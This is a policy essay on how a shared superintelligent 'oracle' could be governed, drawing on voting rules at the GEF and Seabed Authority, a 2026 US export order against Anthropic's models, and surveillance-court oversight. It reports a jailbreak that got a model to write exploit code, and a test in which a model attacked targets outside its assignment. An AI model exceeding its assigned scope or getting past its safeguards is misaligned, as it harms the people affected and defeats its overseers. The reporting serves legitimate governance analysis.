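Poorer members need more than seats to use this power. African governments set up a shared office in Addis Ababa to study board papers and prepare common positions before meetings, which suggests that their representatives had struggled to keep up with donors' larger staffs. Voting power also doesn't guarantee funding. In 2025 the Global Fund cut $1.43 billion from grants it had already awarded because it did not expect donors to pay everything they had pledged. Similarly, a bloc of poorer countries in an oracle consortium could stop a rule that gave them no questions, but could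 not make anyone pay for the chips needed to answer their questions.

### Countries and contributions at the GEF

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) finances environmental projects, mostly in developing countries. In the early 1990s developing countries wanted equal votes, as in the UN, and donors wanted votes weighted by money, as at the World Bank. In 1994 they compromised on a double majority, under which a contested decision needs the support of countries that make up 60 per cent of the membership and of donors that have given 60 per cent of the money. Developing countries hold 16 of the 32 council seats, but in a formal vote each council member casts the votes of all the countries it represents.

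Donors who together have given more than 40 per cent of the money can block a proposal, but no single donor has given that much. Developing countries can easily block one too, since they make up well over 40 per cent of the membership. In practice the council decides by consensus, so the rule matters mainly because either group can threaten to use it.

Much of the bargaining happens every four years, when donors negotiate how much to give and what they want in return. The United States used these talks to press for a formula that would divide the money partly according to how well each country had performed. Many developing countries disliked the idea, but the council adopted a formula in 2005. Small countries did badly under it, and in 2010 poorer members got it replaced with one that guaranteed each eligible country a minimum amount.

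### Chambers at the Seabed Authority

The UN's Law of the Sea Convention calls the ocean floor beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority controls mining there. The Authority resembles an oracle consortium because only a few members have the technology to exploit something that all of them are supposed to own.

The seabed authority's council has 36 members. Four are large consumers of the minerals found on the seabed, four are large investors in seabed mining and four are large exporters of the same minerals from land. Each of these groups forms a chamber, and the developing countries among the other 24 members form a fourth chamber. Most important decisions need two thirds of the council and fail if a majority of any chamber opposes them, so three large investors can block a proposal that everyone else supports. The developing countries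 can also block a proposal, but because their chamber is much larger, more of them have to oppose it.

By contrast, once the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the council can reject it only with two thirds of all votes and a majority in every chamber. Two members of a four-member chamber could therefore save a plan that the other 34 council members opposed. If an oracle consortium adopted this rule for questions, its technical staff and two friendly governments could get almost any question approved.

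Poorer members have had some success at the Authority. In 2021 Nauru, with about 12,000 people, invoked a clause that gave the council two years to finish its mining rules. The council must adopt such rules by consensus, and it missed the deadline. In 2024 the assembly, where each member has one vote, replaced the Authority's secretary-general with a Brazilian oceanographer by 79 votes to 34.

The Authority also reserves sites for poorer countries. A company from a richer country that wants to explore usually has to describe two areas of equal estimated value, and the Authority keeps one for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise. This stops the applicant from giving away the worse half. But Nauru and Tonga had no mining companies able to use their sites, so they sponsored subsidiaries of a Canadian company. A poor country with reserved time on an oracle might likewise hand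 it to a foreign company for a fee.

Governments rewrote the seabed mining rules in 1994, largely to persuade the United States to join. They removed a duty to transfer technology and guaranteed the United States a seat on the seabed authority's council, in the group for major mineral consumers, but the country still has not joined. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days.

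### A double majority for an oracle

The GEF's rule could be applied to a hypothetical consortium of ten countries in which A pays 40 per cent of the costs, B 24, C 12, D 8 and E 6, while F, G, H, I and J pay 2 per cent each. A decision would need the support of at least six countries that together pay at least 60 per cent of the costs.

| Proposal | Members in favour | Share of contributions | Countries | Result |
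|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide all hours by contribution | A, B, C, D | 84% | 4 | Fails on countries |
| Reserve 20% of hours for poor countries | C to J | 36% | 8 | Fails on contributions |
| Reserve 5% of hours for poor countries | A, C, F to J | 62% | 7 | Passes |

The Banzhaf index shows how the rule shifts power.

| Rule | A's power | B's power | Power of each 2% member | Combinations of votes that pass |
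|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of contributions | 50.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% | 37% |
| 60% of countries | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 38% |
| Both | 28.0% | 9.7% | 7.2% | 24% |

The double majority helps the small members a lot, but it makes decisions harder for the consortium to reach. A falls just short of a veto because the other nine members pay exactly the 60 per cent needed to pass a decision. If A's share rose to 41 per cent, nothing could pass without it. In MacAskill's project, where the United States would hold 52 per cent, a double majority would let it keep its veto but stop it from deciding alone. A requirement for the founders' consent, which his draft treaty omits, would have the same effect.

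The five smallest members can block any decision if they vote together. But the five largest need to persuade only one of them, and could offer it a loan or extra hours of access. The studies of aid to Security Council members suggest that the five largest would try this. If a decision required seven votes, they would have to persuade two.

### Arguments for and against wide membership

The moral case for wide membership is that people should have some say in decisions that could change their lives. An oracle's answers might ruin a country's main export or help a neighbour invade, even if the country had not helped pay for the oracle. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley complained that small states often have no chance to influence the rules that affect them.

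Giving countries a say also has a practical benefit, because those without one may build rival institutions. Emerging economies waited five years for the US Congress to approve a modest shift of IMF votes agreed in 2010. In the meantime, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded a development bank, and China led the creation of another. China might have done this anyway, but the delay helped it to recruit partners. China has since proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a 2025 study by Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues for the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for a global system centred on the UN. The argument helps countries such as India more than Malawi, though, because only a country with money and engineers can threaten to build a rival.

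Critics of wide membership can cite the Authority's slow progress on seabed mining rules. It began work on them around 2014 and had not finished when Nauru's deadline passed in 2023. Some members wanted the delay because they oppose mining. Delay would do more harm in a consortium that had to answer questions during an epidemic.

Security is a more serious objection. If each of 193 governments had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86 per cent. But a country can vote on the rules without reading the answers. At the Global Fund, 20 people vote on behalf of most of the world. A consortium could let a similar number of representatives set the rules and have a smaller, vetted staff handle secret material. The representatives would have to trust that staff to tell them whether members were obeying the rules.

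Wide membership could also deter the United States, the state that matters most, from joining. It has rejected global governance of AI, and the seabed case suggests that even large concessions may not persuade it to join. Without it, an oracle consortium's rules might seem fair to almost everyone but not apply to any leading oracle. That is a good reason to give the United States a veto over some decisions, such as the budget, but not over how many questions the poorest members may ask.

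### Votes, questions, profits and hearings

A country without advanced computing could ask for a vote, a guaranteed number of questions, a share of the profits or a right to be heard. It could have any one of these without the others, though they are often grouped as "inclusion".

A right to be heard is the easiest to grant, and the UN's Dialogue already offers something like it. A government can use this right to warn others about a danger they have overlooked. For an oracle, the right would need to include notice of questions, because a country can't object to a question about its mineral deposits or debts if it doesn't know the question has been asked. Mottley wants a stronger protection, a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. It would protect Barbados from a model in use there but not from answers that other governments had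 obtained.

A share of the profits would be welcome but might be small. If MacAskill's project paid out $500 billion a year, the 10 per cent of equity reserved for countries in good standing would earn $50 billion. Divided equally among five billion people, that would be $10 each, or $200 million for a country of 20 million. The country could spend the money on whatever it needed most, but it would still depend on others for answers.

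A guaranteed right to ask questions would probably be worth more, because a health ministry could ask about its country's crops, water or diseases without waiting for a richer member to take an interest. The ministry would still need people to act on the answers. The UN's panel reports that AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and that the screening prevented blindness because an existing network of clinics provided treatment. The panel also argues that countries may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards.

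A single vote among many would do little for a poor country directly. It would mainly help protect the country's other rights, since a majority that grants 5 per cent of the hours this year can take them away next year. A poor country would therefore benefit most from having both a guaranteed minimum of hours, like the minimum of money the GEF now guarantees, and a bloc veto, like the Global Fund's, over any reduction in that minimum. If it had to give something up in return, it should start with part of its share of the profits.

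## American control of access to frontier models in 2026

A consortium's members would gain little from votes and guaranteed hours if the host country could order the oracle's operator to cut foreigners off. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic such an order, which applied to two commercial models and lasted less than three weeks.

### A company's own limits

Anthropic had already restricted access to a model on its own initiative. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. According to News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*, the company offered it to a small group of firms through a programme called Project Glasswing.

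Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that AISI warned the model could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure.

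On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and others had helped to test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

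### The order of 12 June

Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

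The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. An international laboratory in the United States could receive the same order, and its foreign scientists would then lose access to the machine they had built.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's case as described by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could make a "cyber weapon" work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. Officials also reportedly feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5 (Engadget, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, 2026).

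Anthropic's fullest reply was *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that at least eight other models could write the same code, including some of its own older, weaker ones. If that is right, withdrawing Fable barely reduced what attackers could do. But the test does not address the fear about China, which concerned a different model with fewer safeguards. Lutnick's letter contained no evidence, so outsiders had to rely mostly on the claims of two interested parties.

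Critics also suspected a political motive. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic accepts that Amazon's report existed, so these facts don't prove that the order was a punishment, but a published standard would have made the motive easier to judge.

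### Whether an answer is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and in private. The department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security explains. According to Rozenshtein, nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

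Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users in a list of countries that includes Russia and China, so that provision is an odd basis for an order that also shut out Canadians and Britons.

It is doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. American rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users never see its weights or code, and the department has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it. The government could reply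 that a rival can train its own model on many of Fable's answers. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

Another theory Rozenshtein discusses would matter more for an oracle. The rules define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, so a single answer might be an export if it helped someone build a cyber weapon. The host's officials could then insist on reading a shared oracle's answers and licensing them one by one.

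### How access returned

Anthropic and the government negotiated daily for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 American companies and government agencies regained access, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Anthropic described them as organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

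Hours earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would release its GPT-5.6 models in phases at the government's request. *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Berker, 2026) reports that Altman called this "bad news" and had planned a wider release. OpenAI formally made the decision, but after the order to Anthropic it had good reason to think that refusing would harm it.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to some American organizations while Anthropic discussed access for others, including foreign partners. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government computing power for research and earlier access to its most capable models.

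Anthropic said that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the department's testers and its secretary may have disagreed about the product. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals, who were the subject of the order.

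Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Ten days before the letter, however, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), whose section on frontier models says that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing. Lutnick did not violate that provision, because he relied on a different law. Similarly, an oracle consortium's charter could deny the host country a veto that the country's export laws still gave it.

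### Britain's access

The British government lobbied for an exemption from the June order. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cited a source who saw "zero chance" of special treatment. AISI had tested both models before their release, as a minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but the testing gave Britain no right to keep using them.

British users lost little, because they could switch to OpenAI's models or to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic continued to offer. Competition also gave the American government less reason to prolong the ban, since foreigners could get similar help elsewhere and American companies were losing sales. Competition would not limit the harm or the length of a ban on the only superintelligent oracle in the world. Fable's quick return is therefore no evidence that a government would restore foreign access to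 a system that gave it a decisive lead. The episode was also a dispute between one administration and one company, and another president might have acted differently.

A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This would at least involve the right party, because Anthropic could not promise its foreign customers that the US government would let them keep access. But a president willing to cut off an ally might also break a guarantee.

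Britain's role as a tester was not secure either. In September AISI disclosed that Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access to its next model, Mythos 5.1. Later that month, news organizations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic had by then declined to submit a model twice in a month. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation for withholding Mythos 5.1, so outsiders could not tell whether the company or the government had made the decision.

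The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI, the British institute, had more capacity than CAISI. AISI has about $480 million in government backing, while The Star puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $10 million.

In early-access tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, AISI found that with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. Without foreign testers such as AISI, the public would depend on OpenAI and the US government for such findings.

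On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He had lobbied for the change and said a summit with King Charles III had helped the talks. When a reporter asked whether the agreement would last, he said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

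### Who decided, and by what rules

OpenAI's limits on Astra resembled Anthropic's in April. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking functions. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

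| Decision | Who decided | Authority | Criterion | How to challenge it | Outsiders involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Ownership of the model | Danger from hacking | Ask Anthropic | AISI tested it |
| Bar on foreign nationals, 12 June | Commerce secretary | Export control law | None stated | Apply for a licence or sue | Amazon's researchers found the flaw |
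| Partial return of Mythos 5, 26 June | Commerce secretary | Export control law | "Appropriate safeguards" | Negotiate | Anthropic held daily talks with officials |
| Limits on Astra's hacking functions, September | OpenAI | Ownership of the model | "Critical" level in its own policy | Ask OpenAI | AISI tested the model |
| Withholding of models from AISI, September | White House, reportedly | A request to the companies | American review first | Diplomacy | Not disclosed |

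OpenAI's criterion was the clearest of these because the company had published it in advance. But OpenAI also wrote the policy, measured the model and picked the testers. A customer that either company turned away could try a rival, whereas a company that Lutnick refused had to apply to his department or go to court. Government control was also much broader, since one official could shut out every foreigner at once. The company still kept the weights and had to switch the models off itself, so a host government could control an oracle without taking possession of it.

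### Candidates for a national committee

Executive Order 14409 comes closest to creating a committee that decides who may ask a model questions. In it, Trump told the Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber-defence agency to create a voluntary scheme, in consultation with other officials. The NSA's director would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covers. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and choose those partners together with officials. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an earlier version reportedly allowed 90 days, but lobbyists got the period shortened.

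This would be a poor way to govern a superintelligent adviser. The government could have the adviser for a month before anyone else outside the company that built it, which is a long time. Developers could attach conditions on how officials used a model, but the order sets no limits on what officials may ask. The test covers only hacking, so it might miss a model that was brilliant at planning wars or designing viruses. Several officials take part, but all of them answer to the president, so by MacAskill and Hadshar's calculation a single leader could abuse the system.

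A secret test is harder for companies to game. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI company, warned that laboratories could "game" the benchmarks that regulators use, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). But a company cannot effectively dispute a result if it doesn't know how the government measured it. By September the administration had also declined to publish its wider AI security framework, and organizations on the left and right had asked for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

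On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Each company would still write its own rules on access, though an auditor might discover that the company had broken them.

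On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*. If this body rationed access to an oracle, Clayton would have a conflict of interest, because the agencies he oversees would be among those most eager to use it. The appointment alone does not give him the power to license models, but Lutnick's letter shows how quickly the administration can find that power in existing law.

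None of these bodies could serve as the controller of a superintelligent oracle, because they guarantee no seats to foreign governments or opposition parties and have no rules for dividing up questions or restraining the government's own use. A few days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a better system, in which the government could block a dangerous model on the basis of outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism. A law of that kind would require officials to give reasons that a court could examine.

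But it would still regulate only the release of models. Chatham House similarly criticizes the government's approach, arguing that restrictions just before release do not slow development. A company could comply with a ban on release and continue to question the model internally, as Anthropic's American employees were legally free to do in June. If the model were a superintelligent oracle, the company's questions could matter more than any the public would have asked.

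## Surveillance courts and intelligence committees: oversight of secret state capabilities

A judge must approve some of the US government's secret surveillance, and congressional committees supervise its intelligence agencies. No judge or congressional committee had to approve the government's decisions in 2026 about access to frontier models. If the government held a superintelligent adviser, the surveillance courts and intelligence committees would probably be the first to oversee it.

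### How the American system works

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the CIA had opened Americans' mail, the NSA had obtained copies of their telegrams, and the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation. The Senate and the House of Representatives each set up a permanent intelligence committee, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

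The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The chief justice appoints its 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts for up to seven years. Before wiretapping someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government generally has to show one of these judges probable cause to believe the person acts for a foreign power or a terrorist group. Only the government's lawyers attend, and the target rarely learns of the order, so usually nobody challenges the evidence.

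Government lawyers send the court a draft application at least a week before they want a decision. The court's staff ask questions and warn the lawyers if the judge is likely to refuse, and the lawyers can then revise or drop the application. The presiding judge told senators in 2013 that his staff met government lawyers as often as two or three times a week (Texas Public Radio, 2013). Frequent contact helps the staff find problems early, but it may also make them see cases as the government does.

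Congress's intelligence committees have a legal right to know about all significant intelligence activities. But for the most sensitive covert operations, the president may limit briefings to eight people: the party leaders in each house and each party's senior member on each committee. They usually cannot consult colleagues or staff. After a restricted briefing on NSA surveillance in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without advice. A senator briefed this way on an oracle's answers would be even less able to judge them.

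### What approval rates can show

The surveillance court refuses very few requests outright. In 2025 it received 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches and denied three, according to a Justice Department report (2026). But it approved only 157, or 61 per cent, as proposed, while modifying 82 and denying 15 in part. In 2024 it approved about 74 per cent of such applications unchanged, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

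The department's count for 2025 makes the court look much more compliant because it includes only final applications. The judges approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, eight of them with modifications. By then the government had changed or withdrawn whatever the judges objected to.

An approval rate near 100 per cent could mean that the judges accept whatever they receive, or that they are strict and the government's lawyers have learned not to submit weak cases. In 2013 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reported that its questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters over three months. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the figure was "practically useless" without knowing what the changes were. An order counts as modified whether the judge shortens the surveillance or only asks for an extra report.

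Lawfare pointed out that ordinary courts, which also hear only from the government when it asks for a wiretap, refused just five of 13,593 applications from 2008 to 2012. The secret court therefore doesn't seem unusually lenient. But an ordinary wiretap often leads to a trial, where a defence lawyer can challenge the evidence, while intelligence surveillance seldom does.

A court that reviewed questions for an oracle could have the same approval rate whether it was careful or careless. Its supervisors could learn more by submitting some applications with deliberate errors and counting how many the judges caught.

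### Errors the judges could not see

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) examined the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The inspector general, Michael Horowitz, found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the first application and three renewals. ABA Journal's *Probe of Russian influence wasn’t motivated by bias, IG report says* reports that he found no evidence that political bias had motivated the FBI's decision to open its wider investigation. An FBI lawyer had altered an email about Page's past contacts with the CIA, and later pleaded guilty. Four judges had approved the applications because they saw only what the FBI and its lawyers told them.

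*Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of its Woods Procedures* (Horowitz, 2020) examined 29 other applications to find out whether the problem was wider. The FBI is supposed to keep a "Woods file" of documents supporting every factual claim in an application. It could not find the file for four of the applications, and for three of those it did not know whether a file had ever existed, according to WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications*. The other 25 applications contained an average of 20 apparent errors or poorly supported facts, according to Reiss Center on Law and Security's *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020).

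That average implies about 500 apparent errors. According to a 2021 report by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the department later told the court about 209 errors in the applications and considered four material. So most of the mistakes were probably minor, although the department was judging its own work. *Justice Department IG Releases Audit of FISA Procedures* (Klehm and Kurup, 2021) describes a further check of more than 7,000 applications, in which about 180 had missing or incomplete files.

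Horowitz's team chose the 29 applications from more than 700, a sample of about 4 per cent. A random check of that size would probably have missed Page's case. The case received attention because he had worked for a presidential candidate whose supporters complained loudly about the surveillance, and most targets have no such supporters.

### Inspections and complaints

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz explained in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) why legislators rely so heavily on complaints. They distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work, from "fire alarms", rules that help citizens and interest groups notice and report violations. They argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms because other people do most of the searching and the complaints concern things voters care about.

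Oversight that relies on complaints works for a pension office, since people know when they haven't received their pensions, but they usually don't know when an intelligence agency has monitored them. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to an NSA programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the agency would intercept their messages.

Four months later the contractor Edward Snowden leaked a surveillance court order requiring a telephone company to give the NSA its customers' call records. The court had secretly approved such orders since 2006, and more than a dozen judges had renewed them. The records covered an enormous number of Americans' calls and included the phone numbers, times and lengths, but not what people said. As a customer of the company, the American Civil Liberties Union could now prove that the programme affected it. In May 2015 an appeals court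 held that the law had never authorized the collection, and Congress ended it that year.

Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, had known about the programme for years but could not legally reveal it. In 2011 he could only warn that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government was interpreting the law. Overseers who are bound to secrecy can recognize abuse but be unable to alert the public to it.

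Even after someone raises an alarm, the official response can take years.

| Secret activity | Began | How it became a public issue | Main official finding | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA interrogation | 2002 | Press reports | Senate committee's summary, 2014 | 12 |
| Bulk telephone records under court orders | 2006 | Snowden's leak | Appeals court ruling, 2015 | 9 |
| Surveillance of Carter Page | 2016 | Dispute over Trump's campaign | Inspector general's report, 2019 | 3 |

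A president who asked a superintelligent oracle how to stay in office illegally might need only a few months to do it. The people harmed might never suspect that the oracle was involved. If an opposition party lost an election because the government had received perfect campaign advice, its leaders would probably blame their own campaign. Oversight would therefore have to depend on inspections.

### Inspecting the CIA on its own computers

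Inspectors can investigate without waiting for a complaint, but they need access to what they are inspecting. The Senate intelligence committee began its study of the CIA's interrogation programme in 2009. For the programme's first four years, the CIA had told none of the committee's members about it except the two leaders. The committee's staff read more than six million pages of the agency's records. The summary they published in December 2014 concluded that the interrogations had been more brutal and less useful than the CIA had claimed. The agency admitted mistakes but insisted that the programme had produced valuable intelligence, and most of the committee's Republicans also disputed the conclusions.

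The staff did this work in a building leased by the CIA, on computers the agency supplied. In January 2014 CIA employees searched the committee's part of the network because they suspected the staff had obtained an internal CIA review. The agency's director, John Brennan, at first denied that anyone had hacked into the computers. He apologized in July, after the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had gained access improperly. A board Brennan appointed recommended no punishment.

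Inspectors who studied an oracle's records on the host's equipment would face the same risk. The host could also ask the oracle what the inspectors were likely to look at next, and hide it before they got there.

### Ministers and judges in Britain

In Britain, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister issues a warrant for interception, hacking or bulk collection, and a judge called a judicial commissioner must approve it before it takes effect. In an emergency the minister can act first, but a commissioner must review the warrant within three working days and can cancel it. The commissioners consider whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate. Their office also sends inspectors to the agencies to check how officials used their warrants, whereas the American surveillance court depends largely on what the government reports.

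In Britain, anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without proving that it happened. The tribunal first ruled against an intelligence agency in February 2015, when it found that GCHQ had acted unlawfully because its rules for receiving intercepted messages from the United States were secret. Campaigners learned about the programmes from Edward Snowden, so an easy complaints procedure did not remove the need for a leak.

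Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, whom Parliament appoints from the prime minister's nominees. Ministers can withhold information from it. In 2018 it ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the government would not let it question the officers involved. The prime minister also reads its reports before publication. In October 2019 Boris Johnson received one on Russian interference, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election.

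Both countries protect their own residents better than they protect foreigners. If the United States hosted a shared oracle, its surveillance court would have little reason to stop the NSA from reading a Kenyan minister's questions. A consortium would need judges from several of its members, with authority over officials in the host country.

### Section 702 and the privacy board

The US surveillance court reviews only the outline of the largest known programme it oversees. Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, lets the NSA collect foreigners' messages with the help of American companies. The programme has nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Once a year, the judges approve categories of intelligence and the rules for choosing targets and searching the results, but they don't approve each target. If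 a target writes to an American, the message goes into the database, and FBI agents can search for that American without a warrant.

In 2022 the court counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The FBI and Congress then tightened the rules. Searches for Americans' information fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, according to AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports a rise to 7,413 in 2025, still 87 per cent below the 2023 figure.

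The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, published a staff report on the programme in April 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post in favour of renewing the law, puts the FBI's compliance with the latest search rules at 98.5 per cent. If that rate applied to all 7,413 searches, about 111 broke the rules. The board's staff thought the reforms were deterring unnecessary searches, but worried that agents might also be avoiding proper ones.

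The search counts may be incomplete. Agents could use a filter to narrow their results to particular people, and the Justice Department only later decided that each use of the filter should count as a separate search. The body controlling an oracle would need to decide from the start whether follow-ups and requests to rephrase an answer count as separate questions. Otherwise, officials could leave them out of the log by treating them as part of an earlier question.

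In January 2025 Trump dismissed the privacy board's three Democratic members, which left it with one member and unable to take formal decisions. Two of them sued. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) notes that he had fired them without cause. In November 2026 their lawyer told an appeals court that Congress had meant the board to be independent of the president, according to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). An oracle's inspectors would need protection from dismissal by the government they inspect.

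Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Most Democrats opposed it because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence, while some Republicans wanted a warrant requirement. Trump then nominated someone else. The surveillance continued because a court order issued in March remains valid until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The new director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*).

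Congress thus influenced an appointment but did not stop the programme. If legislators give a government temporary access to an oracle, they should make every approval under the law expire on the same day.

### Rules for a government's questions

Judges could not review most of a government's questions individually. Suppose officials asked an oracle 10,000 questions a day and judges examined only 1 per cent of them. The judges would have 36,500 cases a year, about 142 times the number of applications that the surveillance court received in 2025.

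Judges could instead approve classes of question each year. Officials could then ask freely about crop diseases or bridge design, but would need a separate order for questions about named citizens, political parties, elections, journalists, judges or legislators. Officials would still decide which class each question belonged to. The FBI's improper searches happened at this stage, when officials were applying general rules that judges had already approved, so inspectors would also have to check how officials classed their questions.

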